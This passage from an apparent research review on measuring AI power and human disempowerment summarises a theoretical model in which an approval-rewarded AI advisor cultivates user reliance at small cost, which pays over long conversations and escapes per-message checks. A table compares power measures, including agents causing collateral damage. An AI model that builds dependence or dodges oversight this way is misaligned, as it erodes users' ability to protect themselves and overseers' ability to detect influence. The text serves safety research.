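An agent that only gives advice changes nothing until a person acts on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a number ε, the share of the time that a person does what the advisor recommends. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done anyway. Each message can change ε for the next round:

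new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. A driver, for example, may come to rely on an assistant's directions and stop checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

In the model, the advisor's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on it more also approve of it more. It can answer as helpfully as possible, or it can "cultivate" reliance with a slightly less useful message. In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade, and cultivating lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. The first cultivating message raises the user's reliance, ε, by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The advisor values each round 5% less than the one before. If the conversation lasts 15 rounds, the added approval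 is worth about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost, so the advisor does better not to cultivate. With 16 rounds it is worth 0.102, and the advisor does better to cultivate. If the conversation never ends, the advisor cultivates for 64 rounds, by which time the user follows its advice about 47% of the time.

Checking individual messages wouldn't reveal that an advisor is building reliance, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do, so it changes no decision at the time. Effective empowerment can also miss an advisor's influence. An advisor that always recommends the same option scores zero, even if everyone follows its advice.

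An AI advisor's measured empowerment would rise as a person followed its advice more often, if the overseer included the person's choices in the state. Suppose the person chooses between two options and takes a fixed default whenever they don't follow the advice. The advisor's empowerment over the choice is 0.05 bits if the person follows the advice a tenth of the time, 0.32 bits if they follow it half the time, and 1 bit if they always follow it. But chat logs seldom record what people did afterwards, and calculating these figures requires knowing how they would have responded to different advice.

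Oberman instead measures what the person could still secure if the advisor gave the worst possible advice. In his example, the person's preferred choice is worth 1 per round and the alternative is worth nothing, so the guaranteed value is 1 − ε. This value falls as the person relies more on the advisor, even if the advisor always recommends the better choice. The person does as well as before but couldn't protect themselves if the advice turned bad. Unlike a measure based on the AI's expected behaviour, this one would reflect the risk from both the obedient agent and the one waiting for an opportunity.

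In the model, a firm cap on ε would limit how much guaranteed value a person could lose, and resetting the advisor's relationship with the user often enough would remove the incentive to cultivate. Neither safeguard would undo harm that bad advice had already caused.

All of this is theoretical, and the figure of 16 rounds comes from numbers chosen for the model, not from data on real users. The model treats reliance as a single number, although someone may trust an assistant about routes but not about money. It also leaves out any effect the assistant has on what people want, and the possibility that they use its advice to make a better plan of their own.

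### The measures against the components of danger

The table compares the main measures against four components of danger. "Untested" means there appears to be no published experimental test. Answers in cells without an experimental result follow from the measure's definition or a worked example.

| Measure | Ability | Aim | Lack of authorisation | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Yes, in games small enough to calculate it | No: all four mice in the corridor score the same | No: permission isn't part of the formula | No: all the friends ordering pizza can have full power |
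| Effective empowerment | Partly: it rose with reward in two games, but the evidence from web tasks is weak | No: the random mouse can score highest | No: a stolen password would score the same as a permitted one | Untested for the AI's own score |
| MEG | Partly: an agent scores zero for outcomes it can't affect | Yes, in a simulated grid; untested on language models | Untested | Untested |
| Making an action useless | Untested | Yes, for a group of agents: 17 shortcuts when useful, 1 when useless | No: both versions permitted the shortcut | Untested |
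| Relative reachability and AUP | Partly: AUP registers gains in what an agent can attain | No: an accident and sabotage can score the same | No: authorised deletions count too | Partly: AUP protected the off-switch in grid worlds, but both can miss a bystander's losses |
| Collateral damage | No: two models with equal success caused damage in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs | No: most of the damage looked careless | Yes: outside annotators agreed with 72 of 78 classifications on which they had a clear majority | Untested |
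| Human power | Untested for the AI's ability | No: assistants disempowered bystanders without aiming to | No: permission isn't part of the formulas | Yes, for bystanders in simulated grids; untested for advice and for real people |
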